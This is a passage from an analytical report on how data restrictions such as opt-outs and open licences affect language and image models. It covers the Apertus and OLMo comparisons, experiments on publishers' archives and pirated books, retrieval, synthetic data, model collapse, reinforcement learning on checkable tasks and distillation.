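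OLMo gives similar evidence at the smaller size. The base models of OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B differ by only 1.7 points in reasoning, maths and code. After post-training for step-by-step reasoning, OLMo scores 74.2 on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and Apertus scores 22.9 in its thinking mode. Pretraining may have contributed to this 51-point gap, since OLMo's base model was already 11 points better on one of the harder maths tests. But pretraining can hardly explain the whole gap on its own, and neither can the exclusion of newspapers that opted out.

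Choices that a data rule leaves open also affect scores. The base version of OLMo 3 32B scores 9.2 points higher than Apertus 1.5 70B in reasoning, maths and code, although it has fewer than half as many parameters. OLMo would have had to train on about 37 trillion tokens to use as much computation as Apertus, so more computation probably doesn't explain its lead. It trails by 5.9 points on multilingual tests. About 40% of the first 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus were in languages other than English. That was a decision about which users to serve, and it would have lowered the model's English scores under any data rule.

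OLMo is an imperfect control for measuring the effect of opt-outs. Kandpal and colleagues classify an earlier OLMo model as trained on unlicensed text, but Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so any developer who uses it misses some of the pages that Apertus misses.

Computation and money explain another part of the gap, though nobody can say how much. At six operations per parameter per token, the first 70B Apertus took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. Kaplan put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below $10^{26}$, so those models may have used up to 16 times as much. The leading companies can also run many more trial experiments before settling on a recipe. Xu and colleagues list a core team of 23 people and a larger group of contributors, who used a public supercomputer shared with other projects. More computing time would have helped with problems like the halved token budget and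 the low learning rate.

The amount of text removed under the opt-out rule probably had little effect on performance. Removing 8% of a 36-trillion-token corpus would raise the loss by less than 0.001 under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. The remaining text was enough for 15 trillion tokens of training, and the second Apertus improved greatly even though the rule was not loosened.

Data could still explain more of the gap than these comparisons suggest, for three reasons. The benchmark groups are too broad to reveal a specialist loss like the medical one that Fan and colleagues found, and larger models may lose more rare facts than small ones. Licence checks on post-training data could account for some of the 15.3 points. They can't have barred Apertus from all such data, since Xu and colleagues used prompts from OLMo's own post-training data, but K2-V2's team may have used material that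 Apertus's team couldn't.

The third is private data. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Ibrahim that commercial developers often train on licensed or undisclosed datasets, and thought this might leave Apertus slightly behind in quality. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, also thinks that a fully open model is at a disadvantage because of the data it can't use. Private data may explain the 11.5-point gap between K2-V2 and Gemma 4, but no one can check unless Google publishes its training data.

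Apertus 1.5 doesn't show how capable a model trained only on permitted text can be either, because models from outside the project helped to train it. Larger models generated the worked solutions in its reasoning examples, and a Qwen model evaluated its answers during the later stages of post-training. Some of its improvement may come indirectly from text that the opt-out rule would have excluded.

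## Knowledge and styles that depend on particular works

The benchmarks used to compare Comma and Apertus with other models mostly measure abilities that many different texts can teach. But the name of a minor character in a little-read novel may appear only in that novel. Fan and colleagues' medical results hinted that restrictions reduce performance most where few texts contain the knowledge. Other researchers have looked for such losses by adding particular works to the training data or removing them.

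### Norwegian books and newspapers

In late 2023, groups representing Norwegian publishers told the government that they wanted compensation if AI developers trained on their books. The culture ministry asked the National Library of Norway for evidence on what such material contributes to AI models. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers, and the rights-holders agreed to let it run an experiment.

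For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), the library and two universities built two corpora. The base corpus had 40 billion words, and the extended one added books and newspapers that publishers control, for a total of 82 billion. Both included ordinary web pages, many of them presumably under copyright, so the experiment measures the value of publishers' archives, not of copyrighted text in general.

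The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each corpus, using about 256 billion tokens each time. They also trained the base model further on each of nine selections from the publishers' material, using about 40 billion more tokens each time. They then tested the models on 28 tasks in Norwegian, such as summarising, translating and answering quiz questions.

| Publishers' text added | Words (billions) | Change relative to the base model's score |
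|---|---|---|
| All books and newspapers (extended corpus) | 26.1 | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Adding newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain with about a third of the words. The figures for the selections probably overstate the benefit of the added text, because those models trained for longer than the base model and no control model spent the extra training on ordinary text. The extended model had no extra training, but about 16 billion of its added words didn't come from the publishers. Most were probably in other languages, since the researchers added foreign text to keep the balance between languages.

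The drop in scores from adding fiction may reflect the choice of tests more than the effect of novels. None of the tasks involved storytelling, and the model with added fiction wrote unusually varied text. De la Rosa and colleagues want new benchmarks for creative writing and for understanding plots.

The publishers' text made very little difference when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of from scratch. They suggest that either Mistral 7B had already trained on so much text that more of any kind added little, or its training data already included similar copyrighted works. If the cause is quantity, English web pages can largely substitute for Norwegian books. If Mistral 7B had already trained on similar works, the experiment doesn't show how well a model does without them. Mistral hasn't published its training data, so nobody outside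 the company can tell which explanation is right. The gap between the models trained with and without the publishers' text also narrowed after the researchers trained them on about 5,000 examples of instructions and good answers.

Some rights-holders reacted to the results by asking to reinterpret the agreements covering part of the base corpus. The team had to drop about a billion words of newspapers before releasing any models. The models it trained without the newspapers performed as well as the earlier ones.

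### What models remember of pirated books

An average over 28 tasks can't show whether a model knows a particular book. Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested for such knowledge in *Cloze Encounters*, using 12,916 books. Of these, 6,349 were in Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that a programmer posted online for training language models. From each book they took up to 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens, each containing a single name. They hid the name and asked six models to supply it, without telling them the book's title. Passages this short rarely reveal the name, so a correct answer suggests that the model has memorised something about the book.

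Pirates may prefer popular books, which people also discuss more online, so comparing the books inside Books3 with those outside it would be misleading. Jia and Nagaraj instead used the year of publication as what economists call an instrumental variable. Books3 covers some years much better than others, with almost 14% of its books dating from 2013 and 2014. The researchers predicted each book's chance of being in the collection from its year, then measured how accuracy changed with that prediction.

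| Model | Average accuracy | Estimated gain from Books3 (points) | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 | None detected |

The gain was larger for books with few reviews on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. Redundancy would explain this, since a model can learn about *The Catcher in the Rye* from the many summaries and essays about it. The drawback for authors is that users are least likely to ask about the books whose text matters most to a model.

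The method works only if a book's year of publication affects a model's knowledge of it only through Books3, which is doubtful. GPT-3.5's training text mostly ends in 2021, so it lacked reviews and discussions of books from 2022 as well as the books themselves. For books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect of Books3 was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. Access to a book's full text shouldn't make a model worse at recalling its characters, so the year probably affects the results in other ways too. Most of the companies also don't disclose their training data, and another pirated collection with similar coverage could have produced the same pattern.

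The law professor Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects to calling this "performance". He argues that filling in a hidden name tests memory of a particular book and has almost nothing to do with how well a model translates, drafts or summarises. He is right that a 23% gain on this test doesn't make GPT-3.5 23% better at anything else. But a test of memory is the right way to find out which knowledge depends on particular works.

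### A model that reads medical trials

A smaller experiment compared training data under different licences within one specialist field. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read an article about a randomised trial and decide whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference. The training set had 2,657 articles. Li thought it was legally unsettled whether a model trained on all of them could carry an open licence, so Li trained the public version on only the 1,431 that were in the public domain or under licences such as CC BY.

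With the same settings, a model trained only on the permitted articles was 1.23 points less accurate (95% interval 0.34 to 2.07) than a private version trained on all the articles, which scored 94.1%. This difference combines the effect of the licence with the effect of quantity, because the rule also removed 46% of the articles. Li didn't train a model on a random 1,431 articles from the full set, which would have separated the two effects. Quantity seems the more likely cause, because the model was learning how to read a trial report, which it could learn from any clear report. More permitted reports might close the gap.

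The rule also covered only the last part of training. Li started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, whose pretraining text is unpublished and may include the excluded articles.

When Li removed the article from each test question, the public model's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 51.6%. A model that always had an article during training might fail without one even if it had memorised some trials. Still, most of the public model's success came from the text supplied with the question.

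### Looking a text up instead of learning it

Retrieval applies the same idea on a larger scale. A program searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which can use them without ever having trained on them. The Zurich chatbot in which Liip tested Apertus works this way. A developer who can't train on a newspaper's archive might therefore get permission to search it. (For a rule meant to keep dangerous knowledge from users, retrieval is a loophole.)

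Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, measured how much retrieval can make up for restricted training data. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on parts of the Open License Corpus and compared their perplexity with that of Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the unrestricted Pile. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

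Across 14 kinds of text, the model trained only on public-domain text averaged 29.1, against 11.4 for Pythia (lower is better). Adding material under permissive software licences, mostly code, reduced the average to 17.3, and adding text whose licence requires credit, such as Wikipedia and many scientific papers, reduced it to 16.0. The model fell furthest behind Pythia on subjects that the permitted text didn't cover. When trained on public-domain text and permissively licensed software, it nearly matched Pythia on court decisions (5.7 against 5.6) and slightly beat it on old books (12.5 against 13.1), but did much worse on news and modern books.

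Min and colleagues then gave this model a store of text to search, and tried two ways of using it. The simpler way puts the best-matching passage in front of the text that the model is continuing. The other, called nearest-neighbour lookup, works token by token. The program finds places in the store where the preceding words resemble the current ones and checks which token came next there. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

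$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda) P_{\text{store}}(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is a possible next token and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1.

| Type of text | Model alone | With passages | With nearest-neighbour lookup | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
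| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Modern books (Books3) | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, nearest-neighbour lookup closed 91% of the gap with Pythia, while retrieving passages closed 27%. The 91% average is high largely because the model with lookup beat Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes. These are probably the easiest cases for lookup, because emails quote earlier emails and hospitals reuse the same phrases. On modern books, lookup closed only 28% of the gap.

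An experiment with the Harry Potter novels suggests why books are harder. The researchers tested the model on each of the seven novels in turn, letting it look up text in a store of about a billion tokens of books. Without any Harry Potter in the store, lookup improved the average perplexity only from 17.4 to 16.5. When the store included the other six novels, perplexity fell to 12.9. Those six helped far more than the other books because only they contained details of the fictional world, such as Azkaban being a prison. Pythia scored 10.1, but it had probably trained on the novel being tested.

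The comparison favours SILO in some ways. Pythia had no store to search, and when the researchers gave it one, it improved too and moved ahead again. Each test also came with a store of the matching type of text, while a general assistant would have to find the right material itself. Searching a store also makes a model considerably slower.

Chatbots usually rely on passages, the method that did worse here. But Min and colleagues' model was small and had trained mostly on code and legal text, so it was bad at using unfamiliar passages. Li's model shows that a newer one can do very well when given the right document.

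Retrieval gives owners more control over their work. If an author withdraws a book from the store, the book stops affecting the answers at once, whereas removing its influence from a trained model is very hard. The system can also record which text it used, so a developer could credit or pay the owner each time. Retrieval doesn't remove the need for permission, however, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still copy text out of the store.

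### Image models trained on open licences

Image generators raise the same questions about style. Most are diffusion models, which learn from captioned pictures to turn random noise into an image that fits a description. For *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained several on Creative Commons-licensed pictures from the photo site Flickr. They found about 67 million usable pictures, of which 26 million allowed commercial use. Stable Diffusion 2, the popular model they wanted to match, was trained on about two billion pictures scraped from the web.

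The shortage of pictures mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers trained copies of Stable Diffusion 2 on random subsets of the scraped collection, automatic quality scores were about the same with 10 million images as with 1.1 billion, and got worse only at 1 million.

In side-by-side comparisons with Stable Diffusion 2, people preferred the open model's picture 37% of the time when it had trained only on the commercially usable images, and 38% when it had trained on all of them. A version with a much larger network matched Stable Diffusion 2, though its extra size makes the match less impressive. That version also trained on the images that forbid commercial use, so it wouldn't count as openly licensed.

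Most of the Flickr pictures had no useful captions, so the researchers generated them with BLIP-2, a model trained on scraped images and captions. These captions brought in some knowledge from unlicensed material, but not all of it. BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears, and a model trained on that caption doesn't learn to connect the name with the drawing. CommonCanvas was less likely than Stable Diffusion 2 to draw famous characters and worse at drawing celebrities. With suggestive prompts, it could still produce something close to Elsa from *Frozen*.

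Stable Diffusion 2 is now an old model, and newer work is harder to interpret. *oboro* (2025) reports quality comparable to that of competing models after training on a copyright-cleared dataset with a fiftieth as many images. *i1* (2026) describes a model that was trained only on publicly available datasets and is competitive with the leading models on five benchmarks. Anyone can download those datasets, but the images in them may still be under copyright.

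### Learning a painter's style from a few pictures

Some researchers have gone further and removed all human art from the training data. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) showed that a model trained this way could invent its own painting styles, and expressed hope that artists would worry less about imitation if generators relied less on their work.

*Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring for artists. The researchers trained a model on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out pictures that contained art. In a hand-checked sample of 10,000, 71 still showed some art, mostly sculptures and logos, but none showed a painting. The part of the model that processes captions had trained only on text, so it couldn't bring in any knowledge of what paintings look like. The researchers also searched for a prompt that would make the model imitate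 Van Gogh and found none.

The researchers then taught the model the styles of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings for each. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters, here for only 1,000 steps. In a study, 42 participants compared the new model's pictures with those Stable Diffusion 1.4 made when prompted with the artist's name, and judged the new model's closer to the artist's style 76.2% of the time. Stable Diffusion had trained on hundreds of millions of images, and the researchers estimate that about a third of them contained artwork.

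Previous exposure to art still helped with imitating styles. When Stable Diffusion used StyleAligned, a stronger technique that copies the style of a reference picture, participants chose the art-free model only 31.5% of the time. StyleAligned worked badly on the art-free model.

The researchers also trained the model on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the results. He found the compositions weak but recognised his way of shading landscapes and shapes. He said that if the pictures appeared online, "I would get people texting me", and called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

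Keeping an artist's work out of pretraining makes imitation less convenient, because users can no longer get the style just by typing the artist's name. But anyone with a dozen of the artist's pictures and some technical skill can restore the style by training a small addition to the model, and many artists display more pictures than that on their own websites. Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect a style. A rule that protected it would have to cover both the people who train these additions and the company that built the original model.

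## Synthetic data and training on checkable tasks

A developer who runs short of permitted text can have a model write more. Several large pretraining corpora already include such synthetic data, and in some experiments it has made training several times faster. But the model that writes the text has usually trained on unrestricted data itself. Models can also improve at mathematics and programming without extra documents, by practising on problems that a computer marks.

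### Making text with a model

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, described a method that later teams have built on:

1. Choose a seed document. Maini's team took passages from C4, a large and untidy collection of web pages. They limited each passage to 300 tokens, because the generator often lost information from longer ones.
2. Prompt the generator to rewrite it. They used a version of Mistral 7B and asked for one of four styles, such as the English of Wikipedia or a series of questions and answers.
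3. Filter the results. Some later teams discard bad output, using simple rules or another model as a judge.
4. Mix the rewrites with human text. Maini's team used equal amounts, so that the model would still learn to read pages full of typing errors.

They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and compared them on eight general benchmarks. The model trained on the mixture averaged 49.4, against 47.4 for a model trained on the same original text alone. Doubling the amount of original text didn't help (47.3). They estimate that rewriting made training about three times faster. But two fifths of the two-point gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and the HellaSwag score fell slightly.

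A generator can also write from a topic, without a seed document. Microsoft did this for its phi models. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1 on 6 billion tokens of selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With only 1.3 billion parameters, phi-1 solved 50.6% of the HumanEval programming problems. For its successor, phi-1.5, Microsoft added about 20 billion synthetic tokens on 20,000 chosen topics, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023). The only human-written text in phi-1.5's training data was 6 billion tokens of code. A generator that works from a topic has to supply the facts as well as the wording, while a rewriter can take the facts from its source document.

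### What rewriting adds

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. Kang's team used unfiltered web pages as the baseline, so a developer who already filters strictly has less to gain.

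Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face started from pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026). They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. A model trained only on the original pages scored 11.82, and one trained on DCLM, the best web corpus they tried, scored 13.77.

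| Pages rewritten as | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half original pages |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Another of their experiments matters more to a developer with little text. They replaced half of the good pages with rewrites of pages that the classifier had rated worst, and the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. Losing text to strict filtering matters more when the corpus is small, and rewriting can recover some of what the filter removes.

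Rewriting helps much less with everyday knowledge. The rewritten formats trailed DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, the two benchmarks where Comma also does badly, so rewriting the Common Pile probably wouldn't fix its main weakness. Some of the gain on other benchmarks may come from practice with the test format. Rewriting text as tables with questions raised the score on SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points.

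Generating text takes computation that a developer could use for more training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, counted this computation and still found that training on rewritten text was worthwhile. The best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% at $10^{22}$ operations. Their largest model, with 22 billion parameters, averaged 0.983 bits per byte with rewrites and 1.061 without (this is a form of loss, so lower is better). It also beat SmolLM2, the model that wrote the rewrites, on 10 of 16 kinds of text with about a tenth of the training computation, so a model can surpass the generator it learns from.

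More synthetic text doesn't help indefinitely. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, the gains from synthetic mathematics text shrank at around 300 billion tokens.

### SYNTH

PleIAs, the company behind Common Corpus, has trained models on synthetic text alone. The company's announcement, *SYNTH* (2025), describes a synthetic corpus that starts from 50,000 Wikipedia articles listed as vital by volunteers. Small specialised models turn the articles into questions, reasoning, conversations and creative writing. For arithmetic, PleIAs took about 3,000 formal exercises and varied the numbers. PleIAs often gives the generating models the answer in advance and has them write reasoning that appears to work it out from scratch. About a fifth of the text is in languages other than English, and PleIAs left out program code.

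PleIAs trained two very small models, Monad (56 million parameters) and Baguettotron (321 million, according to the European Open Source AI Index), on fewer than 200 billion tokens of SYNTH. The company says that Baguettotron is the best model in its class on MMLU, school mathematics and a test of finding facts across several articles, and that comparable models needed 10 to 50 times as much data.

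SYNTH did much worse in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison of corpora, where it scored 10.03, well below DCLM and only a little above the worst-rated web pages (8.83). The test probably put SYNTH at a disadvantage, since it used short English prompts and SYNTH teaches a model to reason at length. SYNTH may be good at teaching a tiny model to work through exercises and still be a poor replacement for the web. PleIAs doesn't expect fully synthetic training to produce a "gpt-5 at home" yet.

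### Second-hand text

PleIAs argues that SYNTH can be released freely in most countries. Its seeds have open licences, and the makers of major open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek no longer restrict what people do with the outputs. But Alibaba, which makes Qwen, can waive only its own rights, not those of the people whose work Qwen was trained on. If Qwen reproduces a page of a novel, an open licence on the output doesn't bind the novelist.

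Because the law is unsettled, Kandpal and colleagues kept model-written text out of the Common Pile, but they included YouTube transcripts produced by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. A transcript follows what the speaker said, so it is likely to reproduce far less of a model's training material than an article written by a model.

Even if the training text is legally permitted, it may not have been enough on its own to teach the model an ability. If a model trained on unrestricted data rewrites openly licensed pages, a new model trained on the rewritten pages may get some of its ability from the first model. Some of Apertus 1.5's ability may likewise have come from the models that helped to train it.

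Roberts and colleagues found signs of this with code and mathematics. Their web pages, from FineWeb-Edu, contained little good material on either subject, but SmolLM2 had trained on specialist collections of both. At $10^{22}$ operations, a model trained only on SmolLM2's rewrites of those pages scored 0.53 bits per byte on code and 0.80 on mathematics, against 1.04 and 1.33 for a model trained on the originals. The rewritten format may have helped, but the researchers think the models learned these subjects through SmolLM2.

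For general text, the generator's knowledge seems to matter less. In the Hugging Face experiments, a generator with 27 billion parameters was no better than one with 1 billion, although the larger one would have contained far more knowledge. Datology AI, which sells data curation, found that training on model-written summaries of web pages worked almost as well as training on Cosmopedia, a much more expensive corpus. The company reports in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that an 8-billion-parameter model trained up to 7.7 times faster on its synthetic corpus than on ordinary web text. If most of the benefit comes from clearer presentation, a generator trained only on permitted text could provide it.

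### Training the generator on permitted text

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, showed that a model can write useful training text without a stronger model to learn from. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of web documents. Then they searched the set for pairs of documents on related subjects, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and trained the model to write one document in each pair when given the other. Finally, they had it write billions of tokens of new documents and trained a fresh model on both the original and new documents.

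They compared this with repeating the original documents and with having far more human text, always for the same number of training tokens.

| | 10 billion original tokens, 200 billion in training | 50 billion original tokens, 1 trillion in training |
|---|---|---|
| Originals repeated | 47.7 | 55.4 |
| Originals and self-written documents | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| Much more human text | 53.2 | 57.1 |
| Self-written documents with factual errors | 15.1% | 8.7% |

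(The first three rows show average accuracy on six question-answering tests. The "much more human text" row had 20 times as many distinct tokens as the originals in the smaller experiment and about 10 times as many in the larger.)

Text the model wrote itself gave a little under half of the gain that more human text would have brought. Many of the model's documents contained errors, compared with 1.8% of the real ones, but the error rate fell as the model was trained on more text.

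Roberts and colleagues ran a similar test of rewriting. They trained generators on only 5 billion tokens of web text, had them rewrite it, and trained new models of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten text. On general text, the best mixture beat the best result from repetition alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. On question answering, repetition was better until the computing budget allowed more than six passes through the text.

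These generators weren't quite independent, because Roberts's team used 7 million tokens of examples from GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to teach them to follow rewriting instructions. People could write such examples instead. That would mean commissioning about five million words, or roughly fifty novels, which is a lot of writing but tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

Nobody seems to have tried either method on openly licensed text. Size shouldn't be an obstacle, because the cleaned Common Pile is about nine times as large as the larger corpus that Yang's team used, and Comma has more parameters than any of these home-grown generators. A generator based on Comma could probably present permitted text in more useful ways, but it could only guess at facts that the Common Pile lacks. He and colleagues found little support for the factual claims in text that Comma generated.

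### Whether models trained on model output get worse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues raised in 2024. They found that when each generation of models learns from text generated by the previous one, rare events vanish and the output narrows. *Context Collapse* (2026) quotes their description of the damage as "irreversible defects".

Chance causes part of the damage. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 documents to train its successor. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor can't learn about the disease from its training data. Every later generation runs the same risk with the rare facts that remain.

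The argument assumes that developers throw the human text away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that if developers keep it and add synthetic text, the error stays bounded. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) also describes this result. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simplified statistical model, that replacing all the human data leads to collapse no matter how large each generation's sample is. It also argues that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome.

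Another proof seems to point the other way. According to *Context Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues showed that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. Many people use the word to mean that quality falls with every generation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could improve every year and still count as collapsed. The comparison is also of little use to developers who can't get that much human text and must choose between adding synthetic text and repeating the human text they have.

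The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping real human data in the corpus as the standard remedy for model collapse. The large experiments mostly support this, though they cover only one round of training on synthetic text. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rewritten text, but their mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. Rewriting is probably safer because each document starts from a different human one.

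Human text from before chatbots has also become more valuable. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023 to limit model-written text in their "natural" data. A developer who collects openly licensed pages today can't easily tell which ones a person wrote.

### Practising on problems that a computer can mark

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids much of this difficulty. The developer gives the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with a set of tests. The model writes several attempts. A program checks the final answers or runs the code, and gives each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In one common version, the weight on attempt $i$ is

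$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r},$$

where $r_i$ is its mark and $\bar{r}$ is the average mark for that problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Over many problems, the model learns ways of working that tend to end in correct answers.

The model writes its own attempts at the tasks during training, so no publisher can withhold them. Nobody owns the fact that an equation has the solution 7. A publisher may own the wording of a textbook problem, but a developer can write new problems or use a program to vary the numbers, as PleIAs did. Programming tasks can come from openly licensed software.

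This training accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and code. One of the clearest measurements comes from DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1. The company applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing it any worked solutions, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI's o3 fits the same pattern, with a much higher overall score than GPT-4o but almost the same pretraining loss. However, nobody seems to have published a full breakdown of the gains for a frontier model, and developers often combine this method with worked solutions from other models.

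This method still needs a capable pretrained model. If every attempt at a problem fails, the average mark and every weight are zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million, that chance falls to about 1 in 60,000. DeepSeek's model could already solve some competition problems before the practice began, whereas a model with random parameters would almost never write a readable solution, let alone a correct one.

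Restricting pretraining text can still limit a model by making its first successes on checkable tasks too rare to learn from. Open licences seem unlikely to do that in programming, because Comma is already competitive on code with unrestricted models that had the same training budget. Its developers haven't tested how much training on checkable tasks could improve it.

### Tasks without an answer key

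Many tasks can't be checked automatically. A program can confirm that code passes its tests, but not that an obituary is fair or that a novel's ending works. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which may do better.

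They are writing about whether AI can automate AI research, and a lack of suitable training data is only one possible reason for the divide. The divide still matters for data restrictions because the substitutes for restricted data tend to be strong in the same subjects. Openly licensed collections contain plenty of code and science, which are also the subjects a program can most easily mark. Journalism and fiction are scarce in those collections and hard to mark automatically, so a developer who can't use newspapers or modern novels has less to replace them with.

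Some developers use another model to score open-ended answers, as the Apertus team did with a Qwen model. Those scores shape the new model, and they depend partly on the text the scoring model was trained on.

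## Distillation from another model

Distillation trains one model (the student) directly on the outputs of another (the teacher). This can pass on far more of what the teacher has learned than having it grade the student's work, which passes on only a little. Developers use distillation to copy the teacher's abilities, whereas they train on web pages rewritten by a model mainly to get more text. Many AI companies forbid customers to distill their models for this purpose.

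### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. In one form of distillation, the student learns to assign the same probabilities as the teacher. The developer runs both models over the same text and measures how far apart they are using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

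where $p(y)$ is the teacher's probability for token $y$ and $q(y)$ is the student's. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it.

Suppose a permitted story contains the words "The wizard was sent to", and only three words could come next. The teacher, but not the student, has trained on the Harry Potter novels, in which Azkaban is a prison.

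| Next word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| prison | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| bed | 0.20 | 0.39 | −0.13 |
| Azkaban | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The large positive term comes from "Azkaban", so training raises the student's probability for that word, whereas ordinary pretraining would lower it if the story actually continues with "prison". The student therefore learns something about the novels from a story that never mentions them.

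Developers often combine the two kinds of training. For Apertus Mini, a family of small models, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, used the loss

$$L = 0.9\, D(p \,\|\, q) - 0.1 \ln q(y^*),$$

where $y^*$ is the token that really comes next. In the example, $y^*$ is "prison" and the loss is 0.77.

This form normally requires the teacher's weights, because the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for a huge number of tokens at every position in a chosen text. A company that sells access to a closed model usually returns only the text, or at most a few probabilities per token. But the model's owner could supply the needed probabilities without releasing the weights.

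### Training on the teacher's answers

The other form needs only the teacher's written answers, so it works with closed models too. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time:

$$L = -\sum_t \ln q(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the question and $a_t$ is the answer's token number $t$.

A written answer shows which token the teacher chose but not how likely the others were. If the teacher completed the wizard sentence ten times, "Azkaban" would appear about three times, so a student could still learn the probabilities from written answers, but it would need many more examples.

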